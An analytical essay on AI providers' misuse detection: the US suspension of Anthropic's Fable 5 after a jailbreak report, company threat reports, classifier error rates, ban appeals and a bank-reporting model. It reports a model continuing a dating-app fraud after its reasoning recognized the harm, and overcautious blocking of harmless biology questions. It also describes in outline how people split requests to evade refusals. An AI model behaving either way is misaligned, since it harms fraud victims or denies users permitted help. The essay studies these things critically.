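In June, the government acted on a report in which researchers had got Fable to find vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how an attacker could use one. By September, the rules had changed and any customer could openly ask Fable to find vulnerabilities, so Anthropic evidently saw no lasting reason to forbid it.

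Customers strongly influenced this. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. So a penalty may lead a provider to block more for a while, but the customers it blocks press it every day to block less. Anthropic has reported that it found no critical jailbreak of the new safeguards in testing, but it has not published anything that would show whether the looser rules let more real attackers through.

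### How much of the effort came first

In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable's safeguards. It also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could study jailbreaks and shut down successful attacks. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this rule had real drawbacks with customers. It adds that its own staff, the American and British governments and private organizations had together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards.

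These safeguards cannot have been a response to a letter that arrived on June 12, so they are evidence that a provider will spend heavily on safeguards without being punished first, at least for a model it has described as too dangerous to release without them.

But the threat of government action predated the letter. By the end of June, Anthropic had been working with officials for ten weeks on the approach behind the executive order of June 2. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who said the government had made clear that Fable would be the first test case for that order. Like the British bookmakers of 2004, Anthropic could see regulation coming. The timing therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic doubled its staff because it feared hackers, government action, or the harm a hacking scandal would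 do to its business.

The classifier is better evidence that the penalty worked. Anthropic considered the reported behavior routine defensive work that posed little danger, yet within about two weeks it built a classifier to block it, to the detriment of its own customers. It might have tightened the safeguard eventually, but it is hard to believe it would have given this finding such priority without the order. The threat was strong enough to make Anthropic do something it thought barely worth doing. This supports the first premise, about the size of the penalty, but doesn't show that the effort was directed at actual misuse.

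### Recklessness or a misunderstanding

Officials blamed Anthropic's attitude. One told Fox Business that the company had shown "recklessness", and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to do one or the other and that he refused. A source close to the company denied this, saying Anthropic had received no details in the first call and never refused to fix anything.

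The officials had some reason to be cautious. Anthropic had spent two months saying publicly that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. When a major investor reported a weakness in the safeguards of the public version, officials could not know immediately whether it was minor. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports the view of Peter Girnus, a security researcher, that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it.

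The evidence on the hole itself favors Anthropic. The company says that three less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from China, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could produce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, also told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report's contents. She and roughly 100 other security professionals then signed an open letter asking for the order to be reversed because it took the best tools away from defenders, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. One critic of the letter replied that most defenders could not use Mythos's hacking skills anyway.

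The government has said little about its own assessment. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the model's risks and not on a phone call. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Anthropic says that researchers from the center later tested both the new safeguards and the ones in place when the model was suspended, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

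Reporters have also found motives that had little to do with the jailbreak. The administration had been quarreling with Anthropic since the winter over its refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that the order was connected to this dispute. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable was even released. Agency officials were uneasy because Anthropic had given about 50 more organizations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had promptly cut off a telecommunications company when asked. On this account, the jailbreak was the occasion for the order rather than its main cause, and better safeguards might not have prevented it.

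*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. This is the most relevant of these reports to misuse detection, because it would make the order partly a penalty for misuse that the provider had failed to notice, which is what supporters of license penalties have in mind. It is also the least certain, because Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said that the White House never raised Chinese access with the company.

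### What another provider could learn from one suspension

With no published rule and only one case, a rival's managers could defend very different estimates of their own risk of suspension. If they count one suspension in a year among five leading providers, they might estimate the risk at 20% a year, which would justify spending a great deal on detecting misuse. If they attribute the suspension to Anthropic's quarrel with the administration, they might estimate the risk as close to zero, as long as they stay on good terms with the administration.

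The government's later statements were meant to encourage the higher one. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's supposedly voluntary process. A person familiar with the matter told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6 suggests that the threat also influenced other companies besides Anthropic.

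A manager who studied the June events would probably decide to show new models to the government early, test them harder for jailbreaks that enable hacking, and make sure that somebody senior could fix or withdraw a model within hours of a call from the government. These are sensible precautions against some dangers, but none would uncover a fraud ring. An administration official told Axios that only models at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government. A provider of weaker models could therefore conclude that the threat did not apply to it, although the criminals who misused Anthropic's models mostly used weaker ones.

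AI companies could also draw harmful lessons from the suspension. Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. A company might also say less in public about what a new model can do, since Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos helped make the case against it. So far Anthropic has instead invited more outsiders to report jailbreaks, but under an agreement that other companies have not signed.

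Published rules would make the lesson clearer. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends a permanent process in which officials would reproduce a reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models, judge its severity and choose a response to match. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4, on which a jailbreak automatically scores 0 if it gives attackers nothing beyond what existing tools offer. The June jailbreak would score 0 if Anthropic's tests are right. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that would clear it, but CNAS also proposes considering whether the same capabilities are already available elsewhere.

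Under either proposal, a provider would know better which weaknesses in its safeguards could cause it to lose a model. However, both proposals grade jailbreaks, so they would not address cases like the gold-trading ring, which did not need one.

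## What AI companies' threat reports show about detection without a license threat

AI providers were looking for misuse well before the Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market. In about early 2024, OpenAI began publishing threat reports, which describe misuse that a provider has found and stopped. Anthropic published three in 2025, and Google now publishes one every few months. The laws of 2026 do not require these reports. The reports are the best public evidence of what providers detect for their own reasons, although each company chooses which cases to publish and outsiders can check few of the details.

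### From a blocked request to a ban

Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 threat report that a classifier had stopped Claude from helping with a grant application in May 2026. The applicants planned to look for mutations that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at escaping the immune system. The classifier blocked every exchange about the project, which would have been enough for a company that cared only about refusing dangerous requests. But the application presented the work as civilian research while placing it at a military institute, and Anthropic opened an investigation.

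The request came from a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. The platform sent its traffic through American servers and used a service that kept no record of the content. Its developers had written a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days and was using consumer subscriptions under new identities within weeks.

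Anthropic also uses what it learns from its investigations to improve its classifiers and other safeguards. Attribution is often the least certain step. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

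In other cases, users supplied much of the identifying information themselves. Staff of Iranian propaganda bodies hid their location but repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation. OpenAI reports that a few workers in a Cambodian scam also identified themselves, for example by giving their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. A provider can ban an account without knowing who owns it, but knowing the owner helps it find their other accounts, and one propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts.

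### Forty-four cases, one of them fraud

The September report from Anthropic describes 44 cases, counting each numbered group and each biology case study as one.

| Area | Cases | Where the first signal came from |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 10 | Not stated |
| Influence operations | 9 | Inside the company in 7, outside tips in 2 |
| Distillation | 7 | Not stated case by case |
| Hacking | 6 | Not stated |
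| Conventional weapons | 6 | Inside in 4, not stated in 2 |
| Biology | 5 | A classifier in 1, not stated in 4 |
| Fraud | 1 | Not stated |

Of the 14 cases with a stated source, 12 began with Anthropic's own systems or investigators. The other two began with outside tips. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, sent one about propaganda on a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI sent the other, which led to a user in Kenya who generated fake grassroots tweets in batches of 50. The true number of cases that began internally may be lower than 12, because an internal investigation can start from a news story or an official's warning. Still, Anthropic's record looks better than that of the Maltese bookmakers that investigated only when an outside body alerted them.

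The fraud case is the closest to the gold-trading ring. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of over 20 dating apps. In two weeks in April, these personas generated about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 real users. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and Claude stayed in character almost every time in the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few of them, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but it continued. A provider that relied on the model to refuse would have missed the operation.

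Most of the studio's accounts came through Chinese proxy networks, which disguise where a user is. Anthropic says it often catches such accounts with its general checks for account abuse. It also banned the accounts in two biology cases, both about toxins, for evading its regional restrictions. These checks help against users in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve, but a fraud ring that worked from a supported country and paid with its own bank cards would probably pass them.

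Anthropic chose its "most notable and novel" cases and says that they aren't typical misuse, so one fraud case in 44 doesn't show that fraud is rare or that Anthropic neglects it. Translating a romance scammer's messages, for example, is neither notable nor novel. None of the seven areas covers people who plan to attack others around them, where a provider may have to decide whether to call the police.

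### How long the operations ran

A bookmaker knows when a suspicious bet arrived and when it raised the alert. For AI misuse, the public rarely gets both dates.

Anthropic's report is fairly clear about how long some of the misuse lasted. A hacker who attacked European political parties worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, used another stolen key for about three weeks. A researcher who planned experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with weaker models, because classifiers blocked the work on stronger ones.

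For other operations, the report's dates give only a rough minimum for how long they ran before Anthropic stopped them. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites, which were already publishing near-identical articles on September 11, 2025. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December on, so this one ran for at least eleven weeks. Anthropic says it stopped the network early, meaning before the sites had built a real audience, but they had published at least 8,913 articles by then. In another case, a former editor of a Russian state outlet in Moldova spread false claims about the country's president before the election of September 28, 2025. Since this ban also came in December or later, it came at least two months after the vote.

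How much a delay in detection matters depends on the crime. One of the ShinyHunters intruders used a single token stolen from a developer to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A provider that notices the next day is too late to protect that company, though it may protect the next victim. The gold-trading ring needs weeks of friendly messages before a victim sends her savings, so a provider that took three weeks to find the ring could still save some of its victims.

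Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes an operation against roughly 30 organizations, in which the hackers got into a handful. After detecting the operation, the company spent ten days mapping its extent and banned accounts as it found them. Those ten days don't include the time the operation ran before the company detected it.

Even a complete set of dates would understate the average time to detection. Operations that finished unnoticed have no detection date, so the average would leave them out.

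### What 832 banned hackers can show

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), by three Anthropic investigators, covers the largest set of cases: 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The study compared each account's activity with ATT&CK, a standard catalog of hackers' techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

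The score has three parts: how threatening the user seems, how much the model helped, and how much harm did result or could have resulted. The investigators add the parts instead of multiplying them, so a user who built working malware still gets a substantial score even if nobody has found a victim.

The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The investigators think hackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. In principle, it could explain all of it. Suppose 200 dangerous hackers and 400 minor ones used the model in each half. If the company catches 50 dangerous and 100 minor hackers in the first half, a third of those caught are dangerous. If it catches 125 dangerous and 100 minor hackers in the second, the share rises to 56%, although the users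 have not changed.

The study also included an account only if Anthropic knew enough about its activity to compare it with the catalog. Hackers whom a classifier stopped at their first request would leave little to compare, so the study probably underrepresents the company's quickest successes. The median account used 16 different techniques, which suggests that many of these hackers did a lot of work before Anthropic banned them.

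In one respect, the study supports the premise that effort improves detection. Guru and colleagues found that the number of techniques was a poor guide to danger. Only 54 users had the model help them move between computers inside a victim's network, but they scored much higher. Anthropic then extended its classifiers to look for such signs. A provider that blocks requests without investigating them would not learn what to look for next.

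Another search had a similar result. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It doesn't say how many of these it already knew about. It also doesn't estimate how much misuse it misses, which would require reviewing a random sample of unflagged accounts.

### OpenAI, Google and the silent providers

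OpenAI's February 2026 report covers seven cases: two scams, four covert influence operations, and a set of accounts that wrote to American officials and analysts in the style of a spy service recruiting sources. It generally describes their size with phrases like "a cluster of ChatGPT accounts". In one scam, the criminals seemed to be talking to hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI based these estimates on what the criminals typed into ChatGPT and could not verify them.

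The other scam used fake law firms that promised to recover money victims had lost to earlier fraudsters. The FBI issued a public warning about it. OpenAI does not say whether it found the accounts before or after the warning, which matters for judging its detection. It does credit Meta with the tip about an influence operation in Africa.

A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. If OpenAI had banned the user at the first refusal, it would not have seen those reports.

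OpenAI's later reports in 2026 were mostly about influence operations. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June, describes two clusters of accounts that probably came from China. One cluster posted comments blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August the company banned Russian users who promoted a dubious think tank. An exception that month was a scam operation in the Cambodian town of Poipet, where OpenAI also blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

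An October case shows how little of an operation may pass through a chatbot. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a fake research center that Russians ran in Latin America. Much of what it published was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

Google has a wider view than either company. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on the use of Gemini, Google's model, and on the work of Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins for victims. The November edition likewise covers both Gemini and tools made by others. Google can therefore learn of attacks that used a rival's model or an open-weight one. But because the tracker mixes these sources, it is a poor measure of how well Google monitors its own users.

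As far as Anthropic knows, its September report was the first time a private company publicly shared evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. If that is right, other providers had either found no such cases or kept them private.

A provider that publishes no threat reports may also never have looked for misuse, like the rival with no investigators in the earlier example. Occasionally another company's records show some of what such a provider's customers are doing. For example, Anthropic disclosed that engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau had sent their requests to DeepSeek. Anthropic saw the requests because DeepSeek was secretly forwarding some of its customers' traffic to Claude for distillation.

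### When the provider is the victim

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. A single request for a data analysis looks harmless, but Anthropic recognized the campaigns when variations of the same request arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It attributed one campaign to Moonshot by matching technical data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and confirmed MiniMax's campaign by checking it against the company's public product plans.

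The figures that Anthropic gave in September were much larger.

| Company | Exchanges counted | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

These add up to about 190 million, roughly twelve times the February total. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* notes that three American agencies, including the FBI, also accused Chinese companies of systematic distillation in the same week. Beijing rejected the agencies' claims, according to The Next Web.

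Nothing published about fraud or weapons has this level of detail across so many cases. OpenAI's scam reports give no comparable totals, and Anthropic's weapons cases describe what people built but not how many requests it took. Self-interest is the obvious explanation, since companies count carefully what others steal from them. Anthropic also had a political use for the numbers, since it argued in its February post that distillation strengthens the case for export controls on advanced chips, which it supports.

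But distillation is also easier to count than most misuse, because it consists of huge numbers of similar requests. Anthropic could also count the messages and invented people in the dating-app fraud, which did the company no comparable harm, because software generated that traffic too. Twelve people typing their own requests would not leave such a pattern. The precise figures may therefore reflect the kind of traffic as much as the provider's motive.

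Anthropic's responses suggest that a provider's motive does matter. It banned the dating apps' accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies and with Apple and Google. To counter distillation, it built special classifiers and also changed Claude to return only a summary of its reasoning, which makes stolen answers less useful for training. That change goes well beyond detection, and a provider seems unlikely to redesign its model to hinder romance scammers.

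Yet even with this motive, Anthropic did not stop the theft quickly. When it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another. Anthropic's total averages over 1.6 million exchanges a day for three months. That may overstate the failure, because Anthropic may have blocked some of these requests, and a company may let a campaign run in order to study it. Even so, a provider with strong commercial reasons to stop the theft was losing answers to a rival on a huge scale. A license penalty could give providers a comparable motive to look for fraud, but it would not make fraud easier to find.

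In February, Google (2026) also described frequent attempts by private companies around the world to extract its models' capabilities, and said it had disabled accounts in response.

### Why providers search already

Anthropic says it publishes its cases because it has a responsibility to disclose misuse. The report gives some reason to believe this, because it includes failures that a company concerned only with its image would have left out. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude complied across many sessions and no safeguard intervened. In an Iranian case, it refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but did worse when the user split the work into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic also benefits from including these failures, since they make the rest of the report more believable. If penalties depended on the misuse found, Anthropic's lawyers would have good reason to cut these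 passages.

Customers give providers another reason to detect misuse. A criminal with a stolen API key runs attacks at the owner's expense, and the traffic appears to be the owner's. Business customers will expect a provider to notice. Investors also care about scandals, particularly when a company is preparing to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic is. Google has a more direct interest because it sells security services. The page with Google Threat Intelligence Group's February tracker includes an invitation to contact the company and get a demonstration.

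Most of these motives give providers more reason to detect misuse that hurts them or their customers, or that makes news. Cases involving Russian spies or Yemeni rockets make news, and stolen keys hurt customers even when the theft gets no coverage. The gold-trading ring does neither, so one would expect providers to put less effort into detecting it. OpenAI's record fits this only partly. Two of its seven February cases were scams against strangers, and it published another scam case in August, though it had no obvious commercial reason to prioritize such cases.

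It is also hard to say what a penalty would have changed. OpenAI's February report, Google's February and May trackers and the 832-account study all appeared before the June 12 order against Fable 5, so that order cannot explain them, though fear of future regulation might. Anthropic's September report covers months before and after the order without separating them. Anthropic has not published a monthly count of investigations opened or its number of investigators, which together would show whether it searched harder after the order.

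### How much a license would add

If a provider already looks for misuse for other reasons, a license penalty has to justify only the additional spending. In the earlier example, the threat to the license amounted to an expected loss of $20 million a year, too little to justify a $50 million detection program. Suppose the provider already spends $35 million on detection because of its customers and reputation, and completing the program would remove the risk to its license. The remaining $15 million is then worth spending because it is less than the $20 million expected loss.

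The same threat fails against a provider that spends nothing on detection, because the provider would still have to spend the full $50 million. A weak license threat would therefore improve detection at companies that already take it fairly seriously, but not at the most negligent ones. A regulator would need a larger or more likely penalty to change the negligent companies' behavior, and would first have to notice them, which is harder if they publish nothing.

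A license condition could also change what the better providers look for. If it required a minimum effort against fraud, Anthropic would have to assign investigators to cases that it might never consider notable enough to publish. Unless it hired more people, it would have to take those investigators off other work, such as the search for weapons programs. A regulator that wanted providers to find the gold-trading ring without reducing that other work would have to set a standard for the whole search for misuse, including the parts that providers already do voluntarily.

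## False positives and excessive reporting

A provider that searches harder for misuse will also flag more innocent users. When the misuse is rare, as planned violence is, nearly everyone the provider flags will be innocent, even if its screening is very accurate. A penalty can make this worse, because a provider that is penalized only for the cases it misses has good reason to report people it hardly suspects.

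### Why a good screen is mostly wrong

Suppose a provider has 100 million users, and 1,000 of them are planning serious violence. An automated screen flags 90% of the planners and 0.1% of everyone else. That is 900 planners and about 100,000 harmless users, so fewer than 1% of the flagged users are planning violence.

The cause is the base rate, the share of all users who are misusing the model, which here is one in 100,000. If 1 million of the accounts belonged to spammers, an equally accurate screen for spammers would flag 900,000 of those accounts and 99,000 others, so about 90% of its flags would be right.

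Suppose employees then review every flag for violence and keep 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. That leaves 810 planners and about 1,000 harmless users, so almost 45% of the remaining flags are correct. The provider has missed 190 planners, 100 in the initial screen and 90 in the review.

At 15 minutes per flag, the review takes about 25,000 hours, or a year's work for 15 people. Investigating the remaining 1,810 cases for 20 hours each would take another 21 people a year. A large provider can afford this, but it would need far more people if the screen produced a new batch of flags every month. Keeping the reviewers attentive may be harder than paying them. Only one flag in 112 is real, so a reviewer who checks 32 a day sees a real planner little more than once a week, among many crime novelists and angry teenagers. Reviewers would struggle to keep 90% of the true flags under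 those conditions.

The provider can also change the threshold at which the screen flags an account. The table adds a stricter and a looser threshold. Their rates are invented but plausible, and flagged accounts go through the same review.

| Setting of the screen | Planners flagged | Harmless users flagged | Reviewers needed | Harmless users left after review | Planners missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
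| Strict: catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 700 | 10,000 | 2 | 100 | 370 |
| Middle: catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 900 | 100,000 | 15 | 1,000 | 190 |
| Loose: catches 97%, wrongly flags 1% | 970 | 1 million | 147 | 10,000 | 127 |

The loose setting finds 63 more planners than the middle one, but it needs about 130 more reviewers and leaves 9,000 more harmless people under suspicion. Whether that is worth it depends largely on what happens to those people next, since a closer look by an investigator does much less harm than a visit from the police.

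### The error rates that providers publish

The best published figure on false positives comes from Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange between user and model and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more. On real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so the share of harmless exchanges it flags must also be close to 0.05%.

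That is half the error rate in the violence example, but it is a rate per exchange, not per account. If each of a user's 1,000 harmless exchanges in a year independently had a 0.05% chance of being flagged, the user would have a 39% chance of at least one flag. In practice, flags probably cluster among people who ask about pathogens or toxins, and most users probably never get one. Still, a provider that suspected every account with at least one flag would suspect far more than 0.05% of its users.

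Nobody knows what share of real weapons requests the system misses. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it and found no single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. This shows the classifiers are hard to beat, but counting the misses would require knowing about the requests that got through. For fraud, the providers' reports discussed here give neither the false positive rate nor the share of misuse missed.

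*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) set the earlier system's thresholds by first capping the rate of false positives and then choosing the thresholds that caught the most attacks under that cap. For example, the system could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate on one set of longer conversations. A provider that feared a penalty for missed attacks would be tempted to cap the misses instead and accept however many false positives resulted.

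Anthropic mostly publishes changes in the number of blocks for its newest models. When Fable 5 came out in June, the company said that fewer than 5% of sessions would involve a fallback to a weaker model, according to CSO. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Fable 5.1 had already cut hacking interventions by around 60%. If the two cybersecurity figures measured the same thing, 16 of every 100 original interventions would remain.

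Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on 5.1. If so, the company has reduced false positives without missing more misuse, which changing the threshold alone can't do. The weapons classifiers also became harder to beat while flagging less. Both cases support the premise that effort improves detection, at least for the kinds of misuse on which Anthropic has spent the most.

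### Eleven million bans

Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and more than ten times as many in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3 |
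| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11 |

In the latest period, Anthropic's bans and the appeals against them both rose about eightfold, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned people more carelessly, or its staff may have become more willing to admit mistakes. It may also have changed which bans it counts. In August 2025 it described the bans as a response to breaches of its usage policy, but by January 2026 it had added breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

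The 42,000 reversals amount to 0.4% of all bans in the period, but about 11 million of the bans were never appealed. If those were wrong as often as the appealed ones, Anthropic made about 1.2 million mistakes in six months. The real number is probably lower, because someone with many fraudulent accounts is more likely to open another than to appeal. But many innocent people don't appeal either, particularly if they had a free account and can use a rival's chatbot.

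### Who gets flagged by mistake

False positives fall mostly on people whose work resembles misuse. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that Fable 5 switched to an older model for his routine work responding to security breaches. These tests were early, but they suggested that the classifiers were reacting to security topics in general.

Biologists faced heavier blocking from Anthropic's Fable 5. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger a downgrade. An anonymous tester, seconds0, gave the model 120 harmless exam questions, and it blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology. The test was small, but the result is unsurprising because Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology blocked.

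In August, Anthropic let Fable answer most everyday questions about health and biology, but still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains why harmless and dangerous questions in these fields are hard to tell apart. Scientists developing a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. A question from a vaccine laboratory may therefore be identical to one from a weapons program.

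Anthropic often doesn't count such a block as an error in its figures. In its account of Fable 5.1, it defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Under this definition, blocking a virologist's harmless question is not a false positive if the question falls under a blocked topic. A provider can therefore lower its false positive rate by improving the classifier or by widening the definition of what it intends to block. A regulator that used such a rate would have to write the definition itself.

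Providers can spare some experts from false positives by checking who they are. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organizations in security and biomedical research to apply for the less restricted Mythos. This in effect creates a group of users with a much lower base rate of misuse. It helps students and freelancers less if they have no organization to vouch for them.

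Some people never learn that a safeguard has affected them. At launch, Fable 5 did not tell users when it limited its help with building advanced AI models. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, it made the restriction visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". A flag can also affect a user's later conversations. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

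### Banks that cry wolf

Since 1996, American banks have filed suspicious activity reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that passes them on to investigators. A bank can be fined for failing to report a suspicious transaction, but not for reporting an honest customer. For example, one bank reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate.

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models how fines for failing to report money laundering affect banks' reporting. A bank pays to monitor a transaction and learns whether it looks suspicious. It can then pay a further cost to report it. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, not how strong the suspicion was. If the bank doesn't file one and the government discovers that the transaction was money laundering, it fines the bank.

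The fine has to be large enough to make monitoring worthwhile. Suppose 1% of transactions are laundering, the bank's judgment is right 90% of the time, monitoring costs $5 per transaction, a report costs $20, and the government discovers 5% of the laundering that the bank doesn't report. About 10.8% of transactions will look suspicious, so monitoring and reporting cost an average of $5 + 0.108 × $20 = $7.16 per transaction. The chance that they save the bank a fine is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.045%. The bank will therefore monitor only if the fine is at least $7.16 / 0.00045, or about $16,000.

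The fine can also be too large. A transaction that looks clean still has a 0.11% chance of being laundering, because the bank's judgment is sometimes wrong. If the bank doesn't report it, the expected fine is 0.0011 × 0.05 times the full fine. Once the full fine exceeds about $357,000, the expected fine exceeds the $20 cost of a report, so the bank reports clean-looking transactions too. The government then receives a report on every transaction, so the reports don't help it identify which ones are likely to be laundering.

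Takáts concludes that raising the fine on banks at first increases the number of successful prosecutions but eventually reduces it. This differs from Becker's argument for very large penalties because the bank is an informant, not the criminal. An excessive fine makes the bank's reports less informative without deterring any laundering by the bank.

The model also implies that fines should be lower for more harmful crimes. Governments investigate these crimes harder, so they are more likely to discover what a bank failed to report. If the chance of discovery in the example doubled from 5% to 10%, the highest useful fine would fall by half, to about $178,000. A fine of $250,000, which would have worked at 5%, would then cause excessive reporting.

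### What an AI provider would report

The provider in the violence example faces the same choice about the flags its reviewers dismissed. About 99,000 of these flags concern harmless users and 90 concern planners, so each has a 0.09% chance of being right. Suppose a report to the police costs $20, and there is a 5% chance that a planner will carry out an attack that investigators trace to the provider's records. If the penalty for missing such a case is more than about $440,000, the provider does best to report everyone the screen flagged, including the people its reviewers cleared.

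The expected loss from a license penalty could easily exceed that amount. For a provider whose license is worth $4 billion, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing it over a missed attack is an expected loss of $4 million. The provider would then no longer act on its reviewers' decisions, so it could dismiss the reviewers, and the police would get about 100,900 reports instead of 1,810.

Customers would do little to prevent excessive reporting, because they usually don't find out when a provider reports them to the police. They do notice when a model blocks their work, and their complaints about this helped persuade Anthropic to loosen Fable's safeguards.

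A missed case can lead a provider to lower its threshold for reporting users to the police even without a license penalty. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI said it had changed its rules and would have reported the attacker's messages to the police under the new ones, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). The company had earlier defended a high threshold partly on the grounds that unannounced police visits can distress young people, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the law firm Edelson, a critic of OpenAI.

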